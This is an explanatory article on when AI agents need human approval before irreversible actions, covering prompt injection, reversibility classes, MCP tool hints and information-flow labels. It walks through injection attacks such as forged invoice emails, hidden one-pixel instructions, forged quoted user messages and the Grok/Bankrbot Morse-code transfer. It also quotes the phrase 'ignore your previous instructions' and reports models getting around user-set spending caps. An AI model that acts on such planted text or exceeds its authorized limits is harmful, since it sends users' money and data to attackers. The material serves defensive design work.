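# When AI agents should ask a human before irreversible actions, if attackers may control what they read

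## Approval gates and prompt injection

An approval gate holds an AI agent's proposed action until a reviewer, usually a person, allows or refuses it. Developers place these gates before payments, deletions, outgoing messages and other actions that are hard to reverse. Agents also read emails, web pages and files from strangers, and an attacker can include text in them that leads an agent to do something its user never asked for, which is called prompt injection. Asking a person before every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and people who see too many requests tend to stop reading them. Developers therefore have to choose which actions need a person's consent, knowing that an attacker may have written some of what the agent has read.

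### Agents, tool calls and contexts

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that decides for itself how to carry out a task and which tools to use. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent plans, acts, looks at the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until the task is done or it needs a person's input. Anthropic divides an agent into four parts. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails the model operates under. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or accounting software. The environment is the setting the agent runs in, including the files and systems it can reach.

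An AI assistant that manages the inbox of a small firm's owner might be able to read messages, save attachments to folders and pay invoices from the firm's bank account. To pay an invoice, the model writes a tool call, which is a request for an action with its exact arguments. Here the request is "pay invoice", and the arguments are a payee, an account number and an amount of $2,300. Ordinary software in the harness then carries out the request.

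The context is everything the model reads before it produces its next step: the developer's instructions, the user's request, earlier tool calls and their results. When the assistant opens an email, its full text goes into the context.

### How a stranger's email becomes a payment

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attack as the work of a third party, neither the user nor the AI, who misleads the model by getting malicious instructions into the conversation. The attack is "indirect" when the attacker never talks to the agent at all and only plants text where the agent will find it. Against the inbox assistant it could go like this:

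1. The attacker emails the firm an invoice that appears to come from its usual printer. One sentence gives new bank details. Another mentions that the owner has already cleared the assistant to settle printing invoices on receipt.
2. The owner, who has not seen the email, types: "Go through this morning's mail, file the documents and pay what's due."
3. The assistant calls its email tool, and the harness copies the message into the context.
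4. The model works out its next step from the whole context, in which the attacker's sentence about clearance now sits a few lines below the owner's real request.
5. The model produces a payment call with the attacker's account number in it, and the harness passes the call to the bank.
6. The bank's confirmation comes back into the context, and the assistant tells the owner that it has paid the printer.

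The attacker needed no password or malware, and the owner's loose wording helped. OpenAI therefore advises against requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. But the owner of a busy firm bought the assistant to make requests like that.

Criminals have started to put prompt injections in phishing emails. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice-fraud campaign that the email security company Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The emails carried invoices for about $88,000, posed as messages from the target's own chief executive or co-founders, and included invented reply chains. Most went to financial controllers. They also contained an instruction that an email agent could read but a person would not see, written in white one-pixel text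 and encoded in Unicode characters that do not show on a screen. Earlier that month, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another security firm, Barracuda, had found phishing emails aimed at people and AI assistants at once.

### Why the model's own refusal is not enough

A well-trained model will often spot such an email and decline to act on it, but it can still be fooled because of how models receive text. Lecture slides from UT Austin explain that the user's request and the attacker's text reach the model in one context as the same kind of tokens, the small units of text that language models process. The slides compare this with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the command and the data to the database separately.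 Language models have no equally strict way to separate instructions from data. Developers can mark which text came from the user and train the model to give it priority. The model will then strongly tend to follow the user, but this isn't guaranteed.

Training has made crude prompt injections such as "ignore your previous instructions" much less effective, and attackers have responded by writing more convincing emails. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces one from 2025, a mundane message about restructuring materials which mentions in passing that the reader's assistant "has full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles and submit them to a compliance system. In tests on ChatGPT, it worked half the time with one particular user request. Filters that scan incoming text for attacks usually miss messages like this because they contain no telltale string.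 OpenAI compares the filter's task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that an attacker succeeds by making a false claim, such as who sent a message or who authorized a request, that would make the agent's action proper if it were true. They reject the usual view of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data. For example, if an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it, the agent must determine whether the approval is real. An agent that ignores everything in outside content will also ignore real approvals.

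The experiments used an email assistant whose user had asked only for a summary, so any email it sent was a mistake. The attacker was a second model, which rewrote its email after each failure, up to 15 times in each of three parallel attempts. It got the assistant to send an email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails without this rewriting. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it lower down in the thread. The assistant, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged a plainer version of one such email as an injection, but then mistook the forged quotation for the user's own words. The same emails, unchanged, worked on three other models 63% to 93% of the time.

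The assistant in the test was instructed to send directly whenever sending was appropriate, without asking the user first. The 96.7% figure therefore applies to an agent with no approval gate, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

Suppose the assistant has checked everything it can about the printer's invoice, and the evidence would look the same whether the printer had really changed banks or an attacker had written the email. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant pays when it sees this evidence. Since *p* is the same in both situations, the attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the real invoice goes unpaid with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or higher. An assistant that always makes the same choice on the same evidence is certain to get one of the two situations wrong. Better reasoning does not help, because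 the information needed to tell them apart is not in the context.

The paper's title claims more than its proof establishes, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge. They do not prove that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment. That depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm decides whether the action was proper, and the theorem takes the norm as given. They also do not show how often agents meet such pairs in practice. They expect the pairs to become more common as agents gain autonomy, but this is a forecast. Extra verification can also help an agent tell the two situations apart. Their examples include cryptographic proof of the sender's identity, a check against outside records and asking the user.

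That last example is effectively an approval gate, and it shows that a gate needs to add evidence the assistant did not have. The owner can get that evidence by calling the printer on the number in last year's contract. Rereading the email and clicking "approve" adds none, so the owner still cannot tell the two situations apart, and the proof applies to the owner as much as to the assistant.

### What an approval gate does

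Anthropic engineers divide the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood. The possible damage grows with every tool the agent receives, so it needs a limit that holds even when the model makes a mistake.

An approval gate does this at the level of the tool call. The harness passes each proposed call to the gate before running it, and the gate returns one of three outcomes:

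- **Allow:** the call runs and nobody hears about it. The inbox assistant opens an email or files a receipt.
- **Ask:** the call waits for a reviewer. The assistant wants to pay $2,300 to an account the firm has never used.
- **Refuse:** the call does not run, whatever anyone says in the moment. The assistant wants to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address.

Commercial products already work roughly this way. Anthropic's apps let users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user can let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. OpenAI has a narrower version in ChatGPT called Safe Url. When Safe Url detects that the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and instructs the agent to try another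 way.

The approval gate has to be outside the model. Putting "always ask me before paying a new supplier" in the assistant's instructions is simpler and does help, but it leaves the model to decide whether the supplier is new and whether the owner has already agreed, using the same context that may contain an attacker's text. An email that can get the model to pay can also get it to skip the approval request. The forged quotations in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments did this by presenting permission that the user had never given.

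Instructions of this kind fail some of the time even when nobody is attacking. In another of their tests, a colleague's email combined a request the agent was authorized to carry out with an unauthorized one, to write to an outside contact. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases. When the user said that external messages needed sign-off, this fell to 12%, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped doing so altogether. A rule that some models always follow and others break 12% of the time may be acceptable for calendar invitations, but it is a poor basis for wire transfers. Limits that the agent can change are no better. According to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), nine of ten frontier models tested by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale got around user-set policies to lift spending caps.

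A gate in the harness compares the account number in the tool call with the firm's list of known payees, so the wording of an email can't change the result. OpenAI compares this to customer service staff who can issue refunds. Their employer expects some customers to lie to them, so a separate system caps the amount. The approval request should also show the reviewer the payee, account and amount taken directly from the call, because an attacker may have influenced any summary the model writes.

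Anthropic also trains its models to pause and ask when a task is ambiguous, and reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. This helps with honest misunderstandings, but an attacker who controls what the model reads can influence its decision to ask, like any other decision it makes.

### A case from May 2026

The clearest public case of outside text leading a deployed agent to take an action that nobody could simply reverse involves Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot, an automated trading agent that transfers cryptocurrency in response to posts on the social network X. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, an X user allegedly asked Grok on May 4, 2026 to translate a Morse code message and relay it to Bankrbot. The decoded message was an instruction to transfer tokens. Bankrbot treated Grok's output as a valid command and sent 3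 billion DRB tokens from a wallet associated with Grok. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts their value at $150,000 to $200,000.

The attacker had reportedly first sent the wallet a digital membership token, and CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* concluded that this token had expanded what the wallet could transfer. An outsider may therefore have changed both the agent's permissions and its instructions.

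No bank can recall a blockchain transfer. ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* reports that 80% of the funds came back after someone identified and contacted the attacker. The recovery depended on the recipient's cooperation because the transfer itself could not be reversed.

The documentation is not strong. It rests on the cryptocurrency trade press and posts by Bankr's developer. The Incident Database entry uses the words "reportedly" and "allegedly", and the OECD entry is an AI-generated summary that does not represent the organization's official views. Still, the accounts agree on the main sequence of events. The far larger theft from the exchange Binance in October 2026 is not a better example, although the thieves used an internal AI tool. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026),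 Binance's incident report describes malware and stolen credentials, not text that steered an agent.

It is unclear who would have reviewed the transfer if Bankrbot had had an approval gate. Bankr's developer said the wallet was controlled by whoever controlled the X account, not by staff at Bankr or xAI. When no reviewer is available, a gate can only allow or block an action. There were good grounds to block this one, because it would irreversibly send a large sum to a stranger and the instruction came from a public post that anyone could have written.

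For each tool call, including the inbox assistant's, an approval gate has to check whether the action can be undone and whether an outsider could have caused it. Filing a receipt in the wrong folder takes a minute to fix, whoever prompted it. A payment to an account number copied from an email may be impossible to recover, and the gate can detect where the number came from only if the software tracks it, for instance by labeling untrusted text.

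## What makes an action irreversible

The misfiled receipt is easy to fix because moving it back leaves the folders exactly as they were. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions that reach a goal, based their definition of reversibility on this idea.

### The planning definition

A planner describes the world as a state, which is a list of facts such as where each truck is and what it carries. An action changes some of these facts. Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, call an action reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the earlier state. Let *s* be the earlier state, γ(*s*, *a*) the state after action *a*, and π a sequence of further actions. The action is reversible in *s* if there is a π for which

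γ(γ(*s*, *a*), π) = *s*

and irreversible in *s* if there is none. The two states have to match in every fact.

Their example is a truck on one-way roads. Driving from A to B is reversible if some route leads back to A, perhaps through C, and irreversible otherwise. If a truck may only enter an empty location, the route through C works when C is empty but fails when another truck is parked there. So the action's name, "drive from A to B", isn't enough to tell whether the truck can get back.

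Whether an AI agent can reverse an action also depends on the tools it has. An assistant that can delete files but has no tool for restoring them cannot reverse a deletion, even if its owner could restore the files from the recycle bin. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Revisable by Design* that a better planner cannot unsend a delivered email or reverse a settled payment. Only a change to the tools or the workflow helps, such as adding a cancellation function or leaving the irreversible steps until last.

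Whether an action is reversible depends just as much on which facts the state includes. Suppose an assistant posts a customer list on a public web page and deletes it an hour later. The deletion restores the earlier state if that state covers only the contents of the page, but no action can restore it if it also covers who has read the list.

The planning definition ignores cost, so an action counts as reversible however long or costly it is to undo. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines an action as reversible within budget *k* if the agent can return to the earlier state at a cost of at most *k*. In its example of a shopping agent, every step costs 1 except returning a shipped item, which costs 10.

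Adding an item to the cart is reversible within a budget of 1. If the agent succeeds, it can remove the item at a cost of 1. If the item becomes unavailable first, the agent can return to its earlier state with a new search, which also costs 1. Placing an order is harder to reverse. Before the order ships, canceling it, searching again and putting the item back in the cart costs 3. After it ships, having to return the item raises the total to 12. Both totals can be higher, because the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to put it back in the cart, and every failed attempt adds to the cost.

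Canonaco and colleagues calculate the lowest cost of a successful recovery separately from the worst-case cost. A low worst-case cost is a reason to let the agent act alone, but a low best-case cost shows only that the agent might recover at low cost. They suggest that the agent ask a person first when there is no acceptable limit on the worst-case cost.

Still, people often don't need the exact earlier state restored. A shopper who gets a refund would hardly mind that the item is no longer in the cart. Classifications made for AI agents therefore include a separate category for actions that another action can offset.

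### Three conditions and five classes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, adapt the idea of reversibility to the tools that agents actually use. They set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

1. A version history, or a copy made before the action, records the earlier state in full.
2. The acting party can write that state back with the permissions it already has, without another person's help.
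3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The misfiled receipt meets all three conditions because the assistant's history shows where the receipt was, the assistant is allowed to move it, and no outsider has looked in the folder. An audit log that lists every deleted record may preserve the earlier state, but it is of little use to an agent that isn't allowed to restore the records.

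An action is irreversible if whoever takes it can neither undo its effects nor acceptably compensate for them. Waghmare and Sufi divide actions into five classes, from harmless to irreversible. The examples below come from tools for databases and for Git, which stores successive versions of a project's files.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Reading rows from a database | Act |
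| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded state, which no outsider has seen | Saving a new version of a project in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited, predictable cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can delete again | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the list of changes that Git will save next | Ask every time |
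| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Overwriting rows in a database without a copy | Never act without explicit authorization |

Creating a table is in R2 because deleting it can leave behind an empty internal table that the database made in the process. Most owners would accept this leftover. If a call has several effects, its class is that of the effect that is hardest to recover from, so a call that edited a private file and emailed it to a customer would be R4.

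Waghmare and Sufi call only R4 actions "irreversible". For an agent working alone, an R3 action is often just as final, since recovery may need someone else. R3 also includes changes to access rights and passwords, and actions that take a service offline. Their classifier's gate refers actions rated R2 or higher to a person and leaves R0 and R1 actions to the client application's existing permissions.

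### Why disclosure is always in the top class

If the inbox assistant emails the firm's bank balance to a stranger, the owner can delete the sent message and, on some systems, the stranger's copy. But the stranger may already have read it, which no tool call can undo. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put every intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4. An organization that documents a reason, such as a reliable backup, may lower the class of other actions, but not of disclosures.

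Other researchers classify the same email differently. Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), Yang, Pu and colleagues treat a cancellation message as compensation for a notification sent by mistake.

Some emails are compensable and others are R4. If the assistant tells a customer that a meeting is at three when it is at four, a second message sent in time repairs nearly all the damage. If it sends the customer a file of other people's addresses, a second message repairs none of it. A gate based only on the tool's name cannot distinguish these cases, because both use the same tool. Treating every email as R4 produces many unnecessary requests for approval, but treating every email as compensable lets the address file out. An agent that reads strangers' mail has good reason to treat emails as R4 by default,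 because an attacker may be trying to obtain such a file.

The rule covers only *intended* delivery, which leaves some cases unclear. Moving a meeting in a shared calendar may automatically notify everyone invited. Waghmare and Sufi classify such a change by whether the agent can restore the calendar, and disregard the notification. But the invitees have still learned the new time, and one of them may have bought a train ticket. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that someone who counts every notification as a disclosure would put the same action in a higher class.

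### Severity, authorization and risk

Many irreversible actions are trivial. When the assistant answers the printer's email with "Thanks, received", the message is R4 because it delivers content to an outsider, but nobody would want to take it back.

Even a grave mistake can be reversible. At 2 a.m. the assistant deletes the firm's entire customer database, which could ruin the firm. But it saved a complete copy a minute earlier, has permission to load it, and does so before anyone opens the database. Had the deletion happened at noon, restoring the data would not have brought back the sales lost in the meantime. A gate that considered only reversibility would hold the thank-you note and let the 2 a.m. deletion through. Waghmare and Sufi therefore present their classes as an addition to limits on severity and authorization.

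Authorization concerns who agreed to an action, and a person's approval of a payment doesn't make the money any easier to recover. If the owner tells the assistant to pay the printer's genuine invoice, the payment is authorized but may be irreversible once it settles. Renaming files in a folder nobody asked the assistant to touch is unauthorized, but takes only a minute to reverse.

An action's risk depends on how likely it is to go wrong and how much harm would follow. A monthly rent payment to a landlord's long-standing account may be impossible to recall, but it rarely goes wrong. An agent that rewrites the formulas in a complicated spreadsheet may get them wrong half the time, but a saved copy makes each mistake easy to undo. Waghmare and Sufi's classes don't account for likelihood, because they describe what happens when a call succeeds as requested.

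### How a gate learns the class

Chrpa and colleagues note that deciding whether an action can be undone is, in general, as hard as planning itself. A gate also lacks the complete list of facts that a planner starts from. It receives a tool's name and the call's arguments, so someone has to specify in advance what the tool can do.

One way to do so is through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. In MCP, a program called a server offers tools, and an application called a client passes the model's calls to it. Since March 2025, servers have been able to label each tool with four yes-or-no hints about its behavior. The list of changes for the July 2026 revision includes none to these hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, defines the hints and gives the value a client should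 assume when one is missing.

| Hint | Question | If missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| Destructive | Can it do more than add things, for example delete or overwrite them? | Yes |
| Idempotent | Is repeating a call with the same arguments free of further effects? | No |
| Open-world | Can it interact with an open-ended set of outside entities, such as websites? | Yes |

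A client that follows these defaults treats an unlabeled tool as the worst case. According to a post on the official blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), many servers provide no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

None of the hints indicates whether a call can be undone. Sending an email only adds a message, so a server can accurately label its email tool non-destructive. Deleting a file is destructive even if a version history keeps every earlier copy. Deletion is also idempotent, because deleting the same file twice has no more effect than deleting it once. Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" differently, for actions that change nothing in the outside world.

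Waghmare and Sufi translate the hints into their classes in a fixed order. A read-only tool becomes R0. Any other tool becomes R4 if it is open-world. The remaining tools become R1 if they only add things and R3 if they are destructive. The idempotent hint has no effect on the class. No combination leads to R2, because no hint indicates whether a further action could compensate for the tool's effect.

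The translation is only useful if the server is honest. The server both supplies the hint and runs the tool, and the protocol does not ensure that the hint matches what the tool does. A malicious server can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files when the model calls it, and the client cannot tell from the label whether the server is honest. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

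When developers first reviewed the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it knew it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore hints from untrusted servers. A cautious hint from such a server is safe to believe, since a false one only leads to an unnecessary request for approval, but it makes no difference because the defaults are already the most cautious settings.

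Clients also have to decide which servers to trust, and the Model Context Protocol blog reports that most trust any server that has been installed. If a user carelessly installs a server that gives a false read-only hint, the client may therefore skip a confirmation. The blog advises developers to use hints for convenience and enforced limits, such as network controls and sandboxes, for safety guarantees.

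### How arguments change the class

Two calls to the same tool can have different effects, so a hint that describes the whole tool may not be enough for a gate that applies to individual calls. In Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, the `execute_sql` tool takes a database query and an optional `dryRun` setting. With the setting on, Google's BigQuery service checks the query and returns statistics about it without running it. Otherwise, it runs the query. The effects of the inbox assistant's email tool also depend on its arguments. A reminder sent to the owner's own address discloses nothing to outsiders, but the same call with an outside recipient is R4.

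Waghmare and Sufi's classifier handles such differences with rules about a call's arguments. Each tool has a base class that reflects the broadest effect it can have. The rules identify narrower uses, such as asking a file editor for a preview. A call gets its class from the first rule that fits, or gets the base class if none does. The classifier assigns R4 to any tool it has no information about.

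A rule that lowers the class should describe a form known to be safe, because checking that dangerous words are absent is not enough. Database queries that begin with SELECT normally just read data, but they can also call functions that do something else. Tools that sound harmless can also have effects. For example, `browser_find` has an option for naming an output file, which an AI system overlooked when it recommended R0 for the tool.

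An organization can also declare its own safeguards to the classifier. If it copies a private file before every edit, it can label those edits R1. The classifier then requires confirmation that the copy exists, and goes back to the original class if the copying failed. The classifier does not make the copy or check that it is complete.

The classifier passed all 738 automated checks. Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the classifier's own rules, so the checks show that the software follows those rules but cannot show that the rules correctly describe what each tool does.

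### How consistently people can apply the label

Waghmare and Sufi's public registry classifies 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They wrote it with the help of AI and still label it a draft. It lists 333 tools as R0, 115 as R4, and 88 in the three classes between. Among the tools that have any effect, 57% are R4. These figures count the tools available, not how often agents use them. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the tool calls it studied to be irreversible.

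The registry and the servers' own hints led to different classes for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared, or about a quarter. The hints gave the higher class for 85 of these and the lower class for 33.

Many of these differences would not affect a gate that asks about everything from R2 upward. Such a gate would make the same decision for 420 of the 481 tools whether it used the hints or the registry. Using the hints, it would ask about 41 tools that it would let through using the registry. The remaining 20 are more worrying, because a gate using the hints would let through calls that it would hold using the registry. Ten of these 20 have a read-only hint, although the registry puts them in R4. The registry may be the one in error, however, because nobody has independently checked its labels.

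Waghmare and Sufi reviewed part of the registry. Sufi examined 150 tools and rated 148, leaving two Stripe payment tools unrated for lack of evidence. An AI system proposed 139 of the ratings, which Sufi approved in batches. Just over half of the 148 ratings (75) matched the registry's, while 67 were higher and six were lower.

| Class in the registry | Tools rated | Same class in the review |
|---|---|---|
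| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The two agreed on 85% of the tools that the registry places in R0 or R4, but on only 21% of those in between. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool in the registry, which lowered the overall rate. If each class were weighted by its share of the registry, the two would agree on about 74% of tools.

R1 had the lowest agreement, with one match out of 31. A reviewer assigning R1 has to know that a record of the earlier state exists, that the agent is allowed to restore it, and that no outsider has seen the change. Tool descriptions seldom include any of this. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the disagreements partly to different assumptions about outside observers and about who carries out the recovery. If agents had to ask a human before using any tool rated R2 or higher, the review would change whether they ask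 for 38 of the 148 tools, including 30 that it moved up from R1.

The review cannot show how often independent reviewers would agree, because Sufi is a coauthor of the paper and saw the AI's suggestions before deciding. AI also helped draft the registry, so where the two sets of labels match, they may share the same mistakes. Waghmare and Sufi proposed an experiment in which three people would rate the tools, but they have not carried it out.

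On this evidence, people can probably agree that reading a file has no effect and that sending it to a stranger is irreversible. They will often disagree about the actions in between if they know only the tool's name, because the right class depends on backups, permissions and observers, which differ between organizations. Some disagreements are about the definition, as with the sent email that Zhai and colleagues call compensable.

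A label is easier to apply consistently when it includes its assumptions. The registry puts `git_commit`, which saves a new version of a project, in R1. But Waghmare and Sufi found in their own experiments that the documented way of undoing it does not fully work while Git is merging two lines of work. If the label were "R1 if nobody else has received the new version and no merge is in progress", two people looking at the same project could check it and get the same answer.

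## What counts as exposure to adversarial input

Filters miss well-written attacks, so a gate needs another way to determine whether an outsider could have caused a call. Information-flow control is a branch of computer security that tracks where data came from and where it may go. It starts with who could have written the text, which software can often check.

### Untrusted means a stranger could have written it

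Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a document's integrity by who could have written to it. An input is untrusted if anyone other than the user or the developer could have. The printer's real invoice and a forged one are therefore both untrusted, since anybody can send mail to the firm. The agent-design paper *Trident* (2026) has a stricter wording, in which a value is trusted only if an attacker cannot influence any of its bytes.

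GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code, applies this idea to its own agents. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that a project's maintainers can set a minimum level of trust, and the agent never sees anything below it. Code that a maintainer has merged into the project ranks highest, followed by posts from the project's owners, members and collaborators, then posts from outside contributors, and finally posts from accounts with no history in the project. GitHub calls the alternative, scanning for malicious content, a cat-and-mouse game in which attackers rephrase their instructions or split them across several fields. GitHub's own method doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account, because everything posted from that account still counts as approved.

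### Exposure, attacks and secrets

An agent is exposed when its context holds untrusted input, whether or not anyone is attacking. The inbox assistant is exposed even when it reads only harmless invoices and newsletters. An attack occurs only if someone has planted an instruction in the input, and a filter may fail to detect it. If a gate treats the agent as unexposed whenever the filter detects nothing, it will let through the attacks that the filter misses.

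Access to private data is a separate risk from exposure to adversarial input. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer the unanswered mail in an inbox. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has also written. The agent might include the figures in its reply to Marco even though nobody has attacked it. An agent that reads only public web pages is exposed but has no secrets to leak. The combination is worse than either alone, as when a stranger posts a request on a public GitHub page and an agent with access to a private project answers it there with private data.

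### Who can write to each channel

| Channel | Who can write to it | What may still be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who has the address | The sender's address, if the mail server has authenticated it |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post there | The owner's own text, if the owner is honest |
| Shared documents | Everyone with editing rights, and whoever wrote what they paste in | Files that only the user can edit |
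| Tool outputs | Whoever supplied the data that the tool returns | Fields that the system generates itself, such as a date |
| Tool descriptions | The developer of the tool | Descriptions from a developer the user has reason to trust |
| Stored memory | The agent, including while it is exposed | Notes that the user typed or confirmed |
| Messages from other agents | The sending agent, and whoever wrote what it read | Instructions based only on the user's request |

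An attacker can choose which sender's address an assistant sees, even when that address is authenticated. For example, if the assistant searches the inbox for "invoice", the attacker can write an email that the search will return. *Trident* therefore treats the address as untrusted, even though it is accurate, until its software has accounted for the attacker's choice.

Web pages can mix trusted and untrusted text. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) counts anything the page's owner cannot vouch for as untrusted, including third-party reviews, comments and listings. Between 15 and 30 hand-written rules per site were enough to mark all such regions on GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. This works for a site whose owner the user trusts, but not for an unknown page found through a search. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, labeling everything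 untrusted would preserve integrity but leave the agent useless, according to *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026).

Access rights show who can edit a document, but not where its words came from. GitHub counts every item in a private project as approved. If a help-desk program copied a customer's complaint into a private project, GitHub would count the complaint as approved even though a stranger wrote it.

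Tool outputs often need a separate trust label for each field. In a bank statement, the bank supplies the date, but the payer writes the reference line and chooses the amount, so both of those fields are untrusted by the strict definition. Costa and colleagues still treated amounts as trusted in their experiments, because they labeled a field untrusted only if an attack in their test suite used it.

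Descriptions of what each tool does enter the model's context before any email. Costa and colleagues assume these descriptions are trustworthy, so the labels will not reveal instructions that a malicious developer hides in one.

An agent's memory can carry an attack into a later session. *PerMIT* (2026) traces a case in which malicious text arrives through a tool call, is saved to memory, and takes effect when the user makes a sensitive request in another session. PerMIT's defense keeps the saved text labeled as untrusted and blocks each tool from receiving it until the user has seen it word for word and accepted it for that tool.

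Text can lose its untrusted label when one agent passes it to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) linked three agents, each running CaMeL, a defense that keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A second agent put the summary into its request to a third, which treated the whole request as its user's words and sent the email. Each agent had followed its own rules. In a larger benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually, and never when the agents passed untrusted values through a separate channel.

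### How labels combine

The simplest scheme has two integrity labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. When software derives a value from two others, it gives the result their join, written ⊔:

T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U  U ⊔ U = U

A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. The same rule applies to the agent's context. If the context has label *c* and the agent reads a message with label *m*, the context's new label is *c* ⊔ *m*. After the first untrusted email, the context is labeled U (tainted), and reading trusted text afterwards doesn't change that.

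Everything the model then writes is also U, including every tool call and its arguments. This is deliberately pessimistic, since the model may have ignored the email, but there is no precise way to tell which parts of a context shaped an output. A rule in Biba's 1977 integrity model forbids reading anything of lower integrity. An inbox assistant can't work under that rule, so taint tracking lets the agent read the email and restricts what it may do next.

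Secrecy has its own label, the set of people allowed to read a value, and the join of two such labels is their intersection. After the agent has read both emails in Microsoft's example, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it may not send the text to Marco on its own.

### The two policies

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) state two policies that they consider sufficient for most practical cases. I(*x*) is the integrity label of *x*, and S(*x*) is the set of people who may read it.

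The **trusted action** rule permits the call *f* if I(*f*) = T and I(*a*) = T for every argument *a* that needs to be trusted. This means the agent may act if no untrusted input could have influenced its decision to make the call or any of those arguments.

The permitted flow rule allows a call that sends data *d* to recipients *R* if *R* ⊆ S(*d*), where S(*d*) is the set of people who were already allowed to read *d*.

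Calls without consequences always pass. Consequential ones, such as payments, need a trusted action. For tools that send data out, Kolluri and colleagues accept either a trusted action or a permitted flow. The owner can therefore tell an untainted assistant to share a private file with someone new, but an email cannot make a tainted assistant do so. Under permitted flow, an attacker might still use prompt injection to make the assistant send nonsense to a colleague, but the message could not contain anything the colleague wasn't allowed to see.

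A failed check can either block the call or turn it into a request for approval. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an experimental feature that offers both options in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for developers. The feature is based on FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system.

### The printer's invoice, label by label

Suppose the owner again asks the inbox assistant to file the morning's documents and pay what's due. Each label below lists integrity first, then the permitted readers.

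| Step | Label of the new item | Context afterwards | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner types the request | T, anyone | T, anyone | |
| The assistant calls the email tool | T, anyone | T, anyone | Allow |
| The printer's email arrives | U, {owner, printer} | U, {owner, printer} | |
| The assistant looks up the bank balance | T, {owner} | U, {owner} | Allow |
| It proposes paying $2,300 to the account in the email | U, {owner} | U, {owner} | Ask: not a trusted action |
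| It proposes writing "Paid, thanks" to the printer | U, {owner} | U, {owner} | Ask: fails both policies |

The gate requires human approval for the payment, regardless of whether the email is real or forged. It also requires approval for the thank-you note, because the assistant has seen the bank balance and the software can't rule out that the note reveals it. If the assistant hadn't looked up the balance, the note would have counted as a permitted flow and needed no approval.

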